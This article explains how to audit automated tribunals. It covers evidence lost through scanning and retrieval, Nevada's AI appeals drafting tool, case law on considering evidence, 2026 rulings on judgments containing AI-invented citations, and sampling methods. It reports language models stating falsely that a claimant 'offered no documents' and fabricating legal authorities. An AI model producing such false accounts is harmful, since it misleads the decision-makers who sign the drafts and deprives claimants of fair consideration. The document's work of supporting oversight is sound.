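# Auditing automated tribunals: checking that the evidence was considered and that the accuracy record is sound

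## Automated tribunals and what an audit of one asks

An automated tribunal is a court, an arbitration body or an agency's appeals unit in which software drafts or makes the decision, whether or not a person signs it. The software works from the case file, which is everything lawfully before the tribunal in one case: filings, exhibits, and hearing recordings and transcripts. An audit examines whether the software received and used what was in the file, and whether the tribunal's figures on its own accuracy are sound.

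Some agencies use AI only to prepare material for a human decision-maker. In Utah, an assistant questions people who claim unemployment benefit and turns their answers into summaries and timelines for human adjudicators, according to a press release from the vendor, Novatio Solutions, *Novatio Deploys AI-Powered Adjudication Assistant to Help Utah Modernize Unemployment Claims Processing* (2026). The UK Home Office has tried out software that summarises asylum interviews. These tools can also lose evidence, but a person still writes the decision. In Nevada's unemployment appeals and the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, the software drafts the decision and a person approves it, a step known as the human sign-off.

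Whether people or the software decide cases depends on how people use the software's drafts, not on any feature of the software. Referees who rewrite one draft in five are still deciding cases, but if they alter only one in five hundred, the software is in effect deciding them, whatever the job descriptions say. An auditor should therefore count the altered drafts before relying on the tribunal's description of itself.

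At all the bodies named so far, a person approves each decision before it is issued. At least one tribunal, the Social Security Tribunal of Canada, states in its AI policy that its members do not use AI at all to analyse evidence, explore facts or issues, decide cases or write decisions.

### The path from evidence to decision

Suppose a warehouse worker misses a shift, loses her job, and is denied unemployment benefit because the agency finds misconduct. She appeals, and her best evidence is a phone photo of a hospital discharge note dated the day of the missed shift. The note has to pass through seven steps intact.

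The first is filing, when a clerk or a program attaches the photograph she emailed to a case. If it goes under her original claim number instead of the appeal number, the drafting software will never receive it. The same happens if the intake system rejects the file's format, or if the file arrives after the tribunal has sent the case for drafting.

Many systems then run images through optical character recognition, software that turns pictures of letters into searchable text. Glare, handwriting or a stamp across the page can make the software misread a date or return no text at all. An empty result may not trigger an alert, because later steps can process it as a document with no words.

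At her hearing, the worker also talks about the hospital, and speech-recognition software transcribes the recording. The software may drop a sentence where two people speak at once, attribute her words to the employer's witness, or omit a "not". If she holds the note up to the camera, the transcript will not include its contents.

The next component is a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which word or word fragment should follow the text so far. Its context window is the largest amount of text it can take into account at one time. Retrieval is a search step that picks passages from a larger store and places them in that window. The search typically ranks passages by how closely they resemble a query. For a query about misconduct and absence without notice, the employer's attendance policy ranks high, while a discharge note that mentions neither work nor absence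 ranks low. If the note falls below the cut-off, the model drafts the decision without it.

The case file can also be too long for the model's context window. This is less of a problem than it once was, because the larger current models can hold a five-hour hearing, which is about 45,000 words at 150 words a minute. But if an operator chooses a smaller model or caps the input to save money, the file may not fit, and the software may cut off the end.

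Some systems summarise the file before they draft. The summary may reduce the discharge note to "the claimant cites medical reasons" and omit the date, which was the only part that mattered. If the system drafts from the summary alone, no later step restores the date.

At the drafting step, the model may have the full note in its context window and still write that the worker "offered no documents". Engineers call this a hallucination, meaning false or unsupported material that a model presents as fact. The model may also leave the note out of the decision's reasoning or apply the wrong section of the statute to it.

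The last step is the referee's sign-off, which is a weaker safeguard against this kind of loss than it appears. She reads a fluent account of the evidence that got through, and nothing in it shows that a document is missing. She can check every sentence and find each one true, but she can notice that the note is absent only if she remembers it or goes back to the file.

### Nevada's unemployment appeals

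Nevada has put most of this path into practice. A person who appeals a benefit decision there goes before a referee employed by the state's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR). The referee holds a hearing, takes evidence from all sides and issues a written decision within 30 days. The pandemic overwhelmed the system, and by 2023 more than 40,000 appeals were waiting. That year DETR began talks with Google about software that could draft the rulings.

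Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) originally planned to send the transcript of each virtual hearing to Google-run servers, which would return a ruling within five minutes for an employee to check, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. Officials said the same work takes a person three hours on average. The state approved the contract in August 2024.

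A month later, officials quoted in Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* described a system that took in evidentiary documents as well as transcripts and recommended whether the referee should approve, deny or modify the claim. It would retrieve material from a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals. That leaves open how the claimant's own documents reach the model, which matters more for an audit. Referees sign the draft if they agree with it. If they disagree and revise it, DETR investigates the discrepancy. This rule gives the agency a useful list of disagreements, though only those a referee noticed, and it also makes agreement the easier choice.

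The agency's largest claims are about speed. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (May 2025), DETR's chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, described the tool as already in use and said that a draft takes two minutes and the referee's check another three to five. In its entry for a technology award, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), DETR claimed decision times up to 75% shorter and "significantly improved" consistency, but gave no accuracy figure.

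Yet in March 2026 DETR was still testing the tool on old appeals and planned to use it "in the coming weeks", according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. So the 2025 figures probably come from trials, although some earlier live use is possible. The reduced backlog isn't evidence for the tool either. Stanfield told Route Fifty that it was "pretty much caught up", but DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, had already put it below 5,000 in September 2024, just after the state approved the contract.

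Problems with accuracy caused the delay. The contract required a 90% success rate, with state workers judging whether decisions were correct, and the state wanted the true rate to be a little higher. In tests, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law, and it did not gather information from all the appeal documents. Sewell told The Nevada Independent that the agency had fixed both problems. He also said that teaching the system to rule accurately "is taking a lot longer than we thought".

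This audit is meant to find the second of those faults, and the 90% requirement is a poor test for it because it concerns outcomes. An appeal has only a few possible outcomes, so a draft can reach the right one without the document that should have supported it, and the workers who mark it correct may not notice that anything was missing. A system could skip documents routinely and still pass. Sewell's statement that the fault is gone may well be true, but The Nevada Independent printed no test results to support it. An auditor would want to see which documents the tool had missed, what DETR changed, and whether the tool now reads the same files in full.

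People disagree about how much the referee's check adds. Stanfield defends a short check on the grounds that referees "participated in that hearing, so they know what they're looking for". That is a fair point about testimony, but it is less convincing for a stack of exhibits, or for the long cases in which he says a decision could take up to a day to write by hand. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, whose lawyers represent claimants, told Gizmodo that the savings appear only "if the review is very cursory". By March 2026 the agency had raised its estimate of the review time to between 10 and 30 minutes. With five minutes for the draft, the total is 15 to 35 minutes, compared with 10 minutes to several hours without AI. So the tool saves a lot of time on hard cases, where a thorough check matters most, and perhaps none on easy ones.

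In *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll argues that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts becomes "the bottleneck" in a process built for speed, and that review will become a formality. He offers no data from Nevada, and none of the figures above could confirm or refute him. A monthly count of altered drafts would partly test his claim. The stakes are higher than for an ordinary clerical check because, as Elizabeth Carmona of Nevada Legal Services explained to Gizmodo, a district court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's on questions of fact, so a referee's factual error may go uncorrected.

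The latest news comes from Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (September 2026), which reported that DETR "began using" the technology to help with appeals but gave no start date, number of cases or accuracy rate. State senator Dina Neal said that nobody had reviewed cases where the system failed or where staff may have wrongly deferred to it. She wants a bill on state and local agencies' use of AI in the session that opens in February 2027. She told Nevada Current that if the agencies answer that all is well, there should be "an audit to make sure that what you said is fine".

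### The two questions

Such an audit has to answer two things. Was the evidence considered? And can the accuracy record be believed?

The questions about evidence and accuracy need separate answers because a tribunal can do well on one and badly on the other. A tribunal may lose a third of its exhibits and still decide most cases correctly, since most exhibits in most cases don't change the outcome, while another may give the model every page and decide badly. High average accuracy doesn't help the person whose one decisive document went missing. It also gives no assurance about the documents if the people who scored the decisions worked from the same incomplete file as the software, because the record will then show no error in exactly the cases where the loss did harm.

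A hypothetical tribunal illustrates both questions. It decides 10,000 appeals a year, each with a case file of 40 items of evidence. A retrieval system passes 12 of those items to a language model, the model drafts a decision, and a referee signs it. The tribunal's own staff have reviewed 500 of the year's decisions and found no errors.

In each case, 28 items never reach the model, or 280,000 a year. Many will be duplicates, cover letters and routine notices that a careful referee wouldn't have spent time on either, but some may be discharge notes. An auditor cannot learn what was left out from the figure of 12 in 40, or from the 500 clean reviews without knowing whether the reviewers opened the other 28 items.

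## What it means in law to have considered the evidence

Courts expect whoever decides a case to consider the evidence, but not to write about every item in the file. They have worked out what this means mostly in disputes where the losing side suspected that nobody had considered the evidence.

The best-known American case is *Morgan v. United States* (1936), which concerned the maximum rates that agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for selling livestock. The US Secretary of Agriculture had set the rates, and the agents alleged that he signed the order without hearing or reading any of the evidence, relying on what his staff told him. The Supreme Court ruled that, if this was true, he had denied them the hearing that the statute required. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear." The officer who made the decision had to consider and appraise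 the evidence, but did not have to sit through the testimony. An examiner could take the evidence, and subordinates could sift and analyse it.

The dispute came back to the Court in 1941, after the agents' lawyers had questioned the Secretary at trial about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that this questioning should never have happened. Courts don't cross-examine judges about how they reach their decisions, and he thought administrators deserved the same respect. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Court said such questioning could be allowed if challengers made a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. Without that showing, an American claimant who has a right to have the evidence considered is very unlikely to find out whether it was.

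Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing. In *Kraska v. Switzerland* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights held that this obliges a tribunal to examine the parties' submissions, arguments and evidence properly, though it may then decide that they are irrelevant. A Swiss federal judge had remarked during public deliberations that he had not managed to read the whole of a doctor's appeal, but the Court found no breach because it saw no sign that the judges had failed to examine the appeal properly. The Court did find a breach in *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994). A Spanish appeal court had evicted a tenant without mentioning his argument that the landlord sued too late, and nobody could tell whether the judges had rejected the argument or overlooked it.

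In *Cepeda-Gutierrez v. Canada* (1998), Judge John Evans of Canada's Federal Court accepted that a tribunal need not mention every document. But the more important the unmentioned evidence, the more readily a court may infer that the tribunal ignored it, especially if it contradicts the tribunal's findings. The refugee board in that case had not mentioned a psychologist's report, though it discussed evidence for the opposite conclusion. The board also said it had considered all the evidence, but Evans dismissed that statement as boilerplate. Under *Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada's leading case on judicial review, a decision may still be unreasonable if the decision-maker failed to account for the evidence. Evans's point about boilerplate matters more now because a drafting tool can add such a statement to every decision automatically, so an auditor should give the statement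 no weight.

*The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026) quotes a similar rule from South Africa's Constitutional Court, which requires a court to bring its reasoning to bear on the material issues and reach a conclusion on them. In all these countries, judges look for neglect mainly in the written reasons, because those are usually all they can see.

### Should courts presume that software read the file?

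In *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926), the US Supreme Court said that courts presume officials have properly carried out their duties unless clear evidence shows otherwise. Canada's Federal Court of Appeal applied this presumption to evidence in *Florea v. Canada* (1993), where it assumed that a tribunal had weighed documents it never mentioned.

Courts have decent reasons to presume that a judge or referee considered the evidence. Judges and referees take an oath or hold an office they can lose. They were often in the room when the evidence came in, and if they run out of time to read it, they know and can ask for more. If every losing party could demand proof of reading, each case would lead to a second case about what the judge had read. That second case would have little evidence to go on, since people rarely keep a record of what they read.

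There is some case for treating software the same way. A program with fixed settings converts and stores every file identically, while a referee may read some files more closely than others. If auditors establish that the program reads phone photographs correctly, they can expect it to keep doing so, at least until someone changes the version. The drafting step is less regular, because a language model can produce different text from the same input. A program can also keep a log of what it received and did, and some laws, including the EU AI Act, require certain systems to do so.

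But the same regularity makes failures worse, because a program that can't read photographs will miss every one submitted, whereas a referee who overlooks a photograph has probably overlooked only that one. The program may also give no warning that it missed them. The judge in *Kraska* knew that he had not finished reading and said so, but software that receives half a file can draft a decision as if it had the whole file.

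Software also takes no oath, and nobody can discipline it. The referee who signs has taken one, so a court might apply the presumption to her instead. But we can be certain only that she has read the draft. A ten-minute review, the low end of Nevada's latest estimate, would give her 15 seconds for each item in a file of 40 and no time for the draft.

Courts presume that a judge read the file because they can't check. This presumption should not extend to software, and the best reason is that somebody can usually check what the software read, if the operator has kept the records. A tribunal that wants a court to accept that its system read the evidence should therefore produce those records, and the court should infer nothing in the tribunal's favour if they are missing.

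An American agency might argue that the 1941 *Morgan* decision protects it from such questions. That argument seems weak for a list of the files a program opened, because the list reveals nobody's thinking. It is stronger for the instructions a referee typed into the system while deciding the case. Even where the law allows such questions, the claimant still needs a right to see the agency's answers.

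### What courts decided in 2026

Without those records, people who suspect that a machine decided their case have little evidence to rely on. In *Fabrication and Delegation*, Bell (2025), the Chief Justice of New South Wales, pointed out that it is hard to prove that an arbitrator used AI and harder still to prove how much. His example was *LaPaglia v. Valve*, in which a consumer asked a US court to set aside an arbitration award. The consumer cited the arbitrator's remark that he had once used ChatGPT to write an article, odd passages in the award, and the arbitrator's hurry to finish before a trip to the Galápagos. A clerk for the consumer's lawyer had also asked ChatGPT whether one paragraph looked machine-written, and it answered that it probably was. ChatGPT's answer is almost worthless as evidence, and the other points are only suggestive. The court had not ruled when Bell spoke in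 October 2025.

Four rulings in 2026 dealt with suspicions of the same kind, on very different proof.

In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, the Quebec Superior Court (2026) set aside an arbitrator's award in a dispute between an association of residential care providers and a Montreal health authority. The award cited several court decisions, an earlier arbitration award and a scholarly article. The case numbers given for the court decisions led to unrelated decisions, a legal publisher confirmed that the earlier award did not exist, and the article could not be found. According to extracts published by the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2026), the arbitrator relied on no other authorities in his own reasoning.

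There was good proof that the cited authorities were false. The judge inferred that AI had been used, and from this that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up checking the result. When the health authority objected that no expert had shown any of this, the judge answered that a civil case needs proof only on the balance of probabilities.

The inference that the arbitrator delegated his decision is weaker than the inference that he used AI. An arbitrator could decide a dispute himself and then ask a chatbot for supporting cases, and the award might look the same. The judge's account of why reasons matter partly answers this objection. He cited earlier judges who had observed that decision-makers often discover that a first impression was wrong only when they try to write down their reasons. On that view, an arbitrator who hands over the writing also hands over part of the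 decision, even if he chose the winner himself. The same concern applies to any tribunal whose software writes every first draft.

The Quebec Superior Court set the award aside because the parties had chosen a particular person to decide and, in the judge's view, he hadn't. A mistake of law would not have been enough, because a Quebec court can't review the merits of an award. Arbitrators may still use clerks and research assistants if they keep responsibility for the drafting, and the judge said that an award with false references or minor use of AI might survive. The blog Administrative Law Matters nonetheless treats the ruling as a warning to anyone who adjudicates, in public bodies as well as private arbitration.

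South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal had already considered the same problem with a human assistant, Milo, who as a trainee in 1999 wrote the first draft of an arbitrator's award. The losing company tried to overturn the award, but the court upheld it because the parties had agreed to the assistance. The court said the question was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues". Milo adds that parties to an arbitration can agree to a larger role for AI if they know what they are agreeing to. In the American Arbitration Association's scheme, for example, the parties check the software's summaries of their submissions before it drafts an award. A person appealing a benefit decision usually has no choice about the role AI plays.

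The Italian case had much better proof of AI use, but the challenge still failed. A civil judge in Oristano, Sardinia, issued a judgment containing a chatbot's opening words: "Perfect. I'll build you the reasoning paragraph in the style of a judgment." The Court of Appeal in Cagliari refused to annul it, according to L'Unione Sarda's *L'AI indossa la toga*. As quoted in La Verità's *Giudice usa l'Intelligenza artificiale, il collega lo grazia*, the appeal judges accepted that someone had evidently used generative AI in the drafting, but held that this did not show that the judge had delegated the interpretation, assessment or decision reserved to him.

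That finding means only that delegation was unproven, not that the judge did the work himself. The leftover text is consistent with either possibility. It continued with a promise to follow "the approach you want to adopt", which suggests that the judge had given some direction, but doesn't show whether he had told the chatbot who should win or asked it to decide. His messages to the chatbot would probably show which. The losing company has taken the case to Italy's Supreme Court, according to TVN24's *Skorzystał ze sztucznej inteligencji. Teraz sprawa trafiła do Sądu Najwyższego*.

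The South African case arose from a divorced couple's dispute over school fees. An acting judge had ordered that the children stay at their private school while the father pursued an appeal. Lawyers for both parents agreed that the judgment contained 11 discrepancies, including wrong citations, quotations taken from other cases, and a case called *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA* that does not exist. They also agreed that the discrepancies had not come from the mother's counsel. On appeal, Wright (2026), in *FJL v TGO*, upheld the order for a majority of two and declined to discuss AI.

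The third judge, Ingrid Opperman, agreed with the order but wrote separately. She called AI the most plausible explanation, certainly for the invented case, but expressly made no finding because the acting judge had not had a chance to respond. She wrote that she would have found a breach of the father's constitutional right to a fair hearing if she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine". She decided the question afresh on genuine authorities, reached the same result, and said she would send the matter to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers. The false citations were proved, but the use of AI was only a probable explanation, and nobody decided whether the acting judge had delegated anything.

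India's Supreme Court is much stricter. In a July 2026 decision that Opperman quotes, it held that a ruling based on fabricated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the precedents affected the outcome. US judges have also issued orders with fabricated citations. An auditor who finds a fabricated citation needs to know the local rule before stating the legal consequence, because an Indian court would set the decision aside, while a Quebec court would ask how much the fault mattered.

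In the fourth case, T. Matthew Phillips sued a Nevada state judge, Mari Parlade, claiming that she had relied wholly on AI to rule against him. A federal judge dismissed the suit in August 2026 because judges are immune from suits over judicial acts, and issuing a ruling is a judicial act even if the judge relied wholly on AI. The federal judge did not decide whether Parlade had used AI or whether the law would have allowed her to. *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made* (Berman, 2026) notes that no fact in the decision supports the allegation. The law professor Eugene Volokh, whose analysis appears in Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*, points out that a litigant can still appeal or file a disciplinary complaint.

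None of these rulings was decided on the ground that an exhibit had gone unread. In Quebec, Italy and South Africa, the parties became suspicious because the text itself contained something absurd. If a system omits the hospital discharge note but writes a clean, well-cited decision, the claimant has no such absurdity to notice.

### Five claims an auditor can test

"The tribunal considered the evidence" is too broad to test as it stands. For any one item, it breaks down into five narrower claims:

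1. The item was available: it was in the case file, under the right case, before the decision.
2. It reached the system: the software received a complete copy.
3. The system processed it: the software extracted the contents and gave them to the model that drafted the decision.
4. It could affect the result: different contents could have led to a different decision.
5. The reasons deal with it: the written decision explains what the tribunal made of it.

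Each of these can be true while the next is false, as the warehouse worker's discharge note shows. Suppose the clerk attaches her photograph of the note to the right appeal, so the note is available. The program that collects documents for drafting accepts only PDFs, and her photograph is a JPEG, so it stays in the case file and never reaches the system.

Suppose the agency fixes this. The software receives the photograph, and its hash, a short code computed from the file, matches that of the photograph she sent. But light from a window has washed out the page, so the text-recognition program returns no text. The system has therefore received the note without processing it.

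With a better photograph, the model receives the full text of the note. But another program has already used the employer's form to classify the case as misconduct, and it instructs the model to write reasons for a denial. No wording of the note could change the result.

In the final case, that program is gone and the model chooses the outcome. The note gives a discharge time of 9 a.m., five hours before her shift. When the auditor changes the time to 9 p.m. and repeats the decision, the draft goes in her favour, so the note can affect the result. Yet the decision she received says only that she missed work without good cause. She can't tell that the discharge time counted against her, so she doesn't think to tell the district court that the doctor had ordered her to rest for the remainder of the day.

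A good discussion of the evidence in the reasons doesn't prove that the earlier steps in this chain took place. If the model receives a list of exhibits that includes "hospital discharge note", it can write a plausible sentence about the note without seeing any of its text. Courts reviewing human decisions have had to infer the earlier steps from the reasons, because the reasons were what they had, but an auditor with access to the system doesn't have to rely on that inference.

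The law doesn't require all five claims to be true of every item. A duplicate or a cover letter need not affect the decision, and even the Canadian test requires reasons only for evidence that matters. But a tribunal can't know that an item is irrelevant until someone or something has examined it, so the claims about availability, receipt and processing should be true of every item in the file.

This is awkward for systems that use retrieval, like the hypothetical one that passes 12 of 40 items to the model. Its operator could argue that *Morgan* lets subordinates sift the evidence and that the search step does the same. The comparison is only partly fair, because a clerk who sets a document aside has normally looked at what it says and can explain why it doesn't matter, whereas the search step has only compared it with a query. No court in the four rulings had to decide whether that is enough.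 Until one does, an auditor should count the other 28 items as unprocessed unless another check examined them for relevance.

The referee can make up for some of what the software misses. If she opened the discharge note herself and weighed it before signing, the tribunal considered it, even if the software missed it. The auditor then has to ask the same questions about her review, starting with whether she opened the file.

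## Listing the evidence the system should have had

To check that every item of evidence was in the case file and reached the software, an auditor needs a list of what should have been there. This list, the evidence inventory, has to come from sources other than the decision system. A list exported from the system would leave out whatever the system lost, so it would match the system's records even when evidence was missing.

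A fault in the British courts, unrelated to AI, shows how evidence can disappear from a case file unnoticed. HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS) runs the courts in England and Wales and some tribunals across the UK. A technical fault in its case-management system could hide documents and data fields from view, a minister said in an answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *HM Courts and Tribunals Service* (2025). HMCTS identified the problem in 2023 and finished fixing it in January 2025. Medical records were among the evidence that sometimes disappeared from view, according to the BBC's *Courts service 'covered up' IT bug that caused evidence to go missing*, and benefit appeals were probably affected most. A judge who opened an affected file would have seen an ordinary file with fewer documents, and a drafting program that drew on the same system would probably have received the same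 incomplete file.

HMCTS first looked for harm in only some of the benefit appeals from the latest three months, though the fault was probably several years old. The BBC reported that staff found 609 cases with potential problems, investigated 109 of them, and judged that one had a "potentially significant impact". HMCTS then decided that it needed no further checks. It later began checking the whole period, about 700,000 cases. By October 2025 it had reviewed 455 potentially affected cases and found one in which a missing document could have changed the outcome, according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security and Child Support Tribunal* (2025). That rate can't be applied to all 700,000 cases, because the 455 already showed signs of a problem and were not a random sample.

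HMCTS told the Law Gazette that the hidden documents were still available elsewhere, for example in the parties' bundles, the sets of papers prepared for a hearing. This defence is partly fair, and it is also the best argument for an outside inventory, since the parties' copies don't depend on the faulty software. Such an inventory works well in child protection cases, where the local authority's lawyers usually prepare the bundle. In a benefit appeal, the department that refused the claim prepares the bundle, and its original copy can't confirm anything the appellant added later. Most of these appellants have no representative, as Benefits and Work's *Tribunals service covered up bug that destroyed social security appeal evidence* points out, which makes it less likely that anyone will notice a gap.

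### Building the inventory and comparing it with the system

For each case, the auditor collects the filing receipts, the mail server's record of messages and attachments, the exhibit list from the hearing, and the parties' own copies. None of these is enough alone. A receipt may show that a file arrived without showing what was in it, an exhibit list may omit documents the referee refused to admit, and a party may believe she sent something that is still in her drafts folder. The auditor should therefore record which sources mention each item in the inventory. If only the claimant's copy supports an item, the auditor still needs to establish whether it was submitted before counting it as lost.

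Each line of the inventory gives the item's description, sender, time of receipt, format and number of pages, with a hash if the original file survives. The auditor compares the inventory with the list of what the software took in. If an item appears only in the inventory, the software never received it. Items that appear only on the software's list may belong to another case, or the agency may have added them without telling the parties, who then had no chance to answer them. When an item is on both lists, the auditor still has to compare the contents, because a file with the right name may contain only part of the document.

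A program can compare receipts with intake records for every case. Asking the parties for their copies takes much longer, so the auditor does this only for a random sample. Nevada's drafting tool is a good candidate for both checks because it failed in tests to gather information from all the appeal documents.

Many of the gaps an auditor should expect come from a few faults, such as unreadable scans and truncated documents. The auditor should list and open every page with an unusually low character count to find unreadable scans. Truncation is harder to spot because the remaining text looks normal, but the auditor can compare page counts and check that the last words of the original appear in the extracted text.

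Attachments go missing when a program stores an email without its attached photographs, or saves a link to an online folder without fetching the contents. Sometimes the upload fails. The Administrative Justice Council, a UK advisory body, found in March 2026 that tribunal users had difficulty uploading evidence, according to Solicitors Journal's *AJC releases report on tribunal digitisation*. Tribunals have also taken some unrepresented people's immigration appeals offline after technical problems or user error, according to EIN, an information service on UK immigration law. An auditor should check whether the paper part of such a file reached the software.

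For each late filing, the list should record when the item arrived and when the software collected the file. If the item arrived after the software collected the file, the draft was written without it. The English civil courts have a similar problem with defendants whose replies are still waiting for a clerk. According to a government answer on Parallel Parliament, their online money claims service allows extra time to check for paper replies before it enters judgment against someone for not responding. A tribunal could do the same, or have the software draft again whenever new evidence arrives, but it may not know how often this is needed. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records that when an MP asked how often the UK's Department for Work and Pensions missed the 28-day deadline for sending evidence bundles to HMCTS, the department replied that the figures were not readily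 available.

Duplicates inflate the count of items, but removing them can destroy evidence. A program that compares wording may treat two copies of a discharge note as identical even if a doctor has handwritten "no work until Thursday" on one. The software can safely merge files with the same hash, but a person should look at near-copies before it drops any.

A wrong case number on a document makes two files wrong, because the document is missing from its own file and appears in a stranger's. An auditor who finds an unexplained document in one file should therefore look for the file it belongs in. A search for the worker's name across the agency's whole document store would find her note, which was filed under her original claim number.

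### Sampling what the retrieval step left out

Suppose the comparison shows that the hypothetical tribunal's software received all 40 items in every case. Its retrieval step still leaves out 28 items per case, or 280,000 a year, which is more than anyone is going to read. Lawyers have a method for this from electronic disclosure, in which each side in a lawsuit searches its own records for documents it must give the other. They rank millions of documents with software, read the most promising, and then check the ones they didn't read.

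The check is called an elusion sample. ACEDS's *There is no one size fits all sample size appropriate for TAR* describes it as a random sample of the documents not due for disclosure or human review. TAR stands for technology-assisted review, and ACEDS is a professional body for electronic disclosure specialists. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the proportion of unread documents that are relevant.

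For the tribunal, the auditor draws 1,500 items at random from the 280,000 left out and has someone read them. Fifteen are relevant, so the elusion is 15 ÷ 1,500, or 1%. The estimated number of relevant items left out is therefore 1% of 280,000, or 2,800.

Recall is the share of all the relevant items that the retrieval step found. If it passed on 60,000 relevant items, then:

recall = 60,000 ÷ (60,000 + 2,800) = 95.5%

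Even a high recall figure doesn't measure how many cases the missed items affect, which matters because the tribunal decides whole cases. If each of the 2,800 missed items belongs to a different case, 28% of the year's 10,000 appellants had a decision drafted without a relevant item. With the same recall, the misses could instead fill all 28 left-out places in each of 100 cases, or 1% of the total.

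The auditor can narrow this range with little extra work by returning to the cases that produced the 15 relevant items and reading everything else the retrieval step omitted from those cases. If none of them is missing a second relevant item, the misses are probably spread across many cases and the true figure is near 28%. If each is missing four relevant items, the figure is nearer 7%. Fifteen cases are too few for a precise answer, but they can show whether the misses are scattered or concentrated in a few cases.

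The estimate of 2,800 is uncertain because another random sample might have contained 10 or 20 relevant items. The table gives the 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of repeated samples. The calculation treats the 60,000 as exact.

| | Fewest misses | Best estimate | Most misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elusion | 0.56% | 1.0% | 1.64% |
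| Relevant items left out | 1,600 | 2,800 | 4,600 |
| Item-level recall | 97.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| Largest possible share of cases affected | 16% | 28% | 46% |

A tribunal may report that its sampling has "a margin of error of ±2%". *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) calls this a mangled way of saying somebody drew a random sample of 2,400. The figure describes the worst case, when about half the items are relevant. It is no help with something as rare as a missed exhibit, because 2% of 280,000 items is 5,600, twice the number the auditor is trying to estimate. The auditor should ask for the number of relevant items found and calculate the interval from it.

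The auditor should also check the 60,000 figure. If it comes from the software's own relevance scores, the recall figure depends partly on how the system rated its own results. To check it, the auditor should draw a second sample from the 120,000 items that the retrieval step passed on. If 750 out of 1,500 are relevant, the 60,000 is about right, give or take 3,000, and an error of that size barely changes the recall.

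An elusion sample also can't find relevant documents that were missed outside the pile it is drawn from. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented example with five million documents. Reviewers mark 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and leave four million unread. A sample of the unread pile suggests that it contains 80,000 relevant documents, which gives a recall of 76%. But samples of the other two piles show that only 225,000 of the documents marked relevant were correctly marked, and that 300,000 of those marked irrelevant were relevant. The recall is then 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%.

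The author, Douglas Forrest, works for an electronic disclosure firm and chose dramatic numbers to make his point, but something similar has happened with real documents. In a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, a 24-person team used ranking software to review documents from an opioid archive. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that a sample of the discards suggested the team had found 100% of the relevant documents, while a random sample of the whole collection gave 64%. The reviewers themselves had rejected the missing documents, so these were not in the pile that the first check sampled. In litigation over insulin prices, on which Forrest has advised the plaintiffs, a US judge refused to accept an elusion sample alone and ordered sampling from the full set.

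Some evidence never reaches an automated tribunal's model, including scans that yielded no text and near-copies that a program removed. An auditor who samples only from passages the retrieval step ranked too low will miss those scans and copies. She should start from the evidence inventory, subtract what reached the model, and sample from the remainder.

The person who judges relevance will also make mistakes. In the Redgrave study, a single expert marked 73 documents in a sample of 1,000 as relevant. When the researchers showed him the AI's reasons for disagreeing with some of his rejections, he changed his mind on 10. As Cameron points out, nobody can tell whether the AI had corrected him or merely persuaded him. If it had corrected him, he had missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%. A reader who missed the same share of the tribunal's documents would have found only 15 of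 17 relevant items, and the estimate of 2,800 should be about 3,200. Two people should therefore read the sample separately, with some of the passed-on items mixed in so that they don't expect everything to be irrelevant.

### Evidence that nobody obtained

A case file can lack evidence the decision needs even when the inventory matches the system exactly. For example, a discharge note may give the date a worker left the hospital but not the time, which the hospital's records would show. If those records are missing because nobody requested them, the software isn't at fault. The auditor should list such evidence separately, because better scanning or retrieval won't produce it. A good way to start is to look for letters that refer to missing attachments and witnesses who mention reports that aren't in the file.

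Whether a tribunal had to gather evidence itself depends on the kind of tribunal. In most arbitrations and civil cases, the parties decide what to bring, and a party who brings too little may lose. Benefit bodies often have a duty to investigate. In *Sims v. Apfel* (2000), four justices of the US Supreme Court said that a judge hearing a Social Security claim must investigate the facts both for and against it. In *Kerr v Department for Social Development* (2004), a case from Northern Ireland, the House of Lords took a similar view of the benefits department, because the department knows which questions matter and the claimant may not. In Colorado's unemployment system, an adjudicator must ask the claimant, the employer or both for more information when their accounts differ (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, 2026).

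A tribunal may also act unfairly if it counts missing evidence against someone without having asked for it. In *MN v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (II)* (2026), a man said he had asked for written reasons in time, and a lower tribunal relied on his failure to give further details of that request. The Upper Tribunal found an error of law because nobody had asked him for those details. An auditor who finds evidence missing should therefore check whether the file showed that it might exist and might matter, and whether the tribunal asked for it.

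Software that drafts decisions has a poor record of noticing such gaps. For *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), Afane, Ouyang and colleagues worked with Colorado's labor department, which gave them its training guidance for adjudicators. They wrote 250 questions about unemployment claims and left out one to four legally required facts in 56% of them, so the right answer to those questions was that nobody could decide yet. They gave the questions and the same legal materials to four AI systems: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and Google's document tool NotebookLM.

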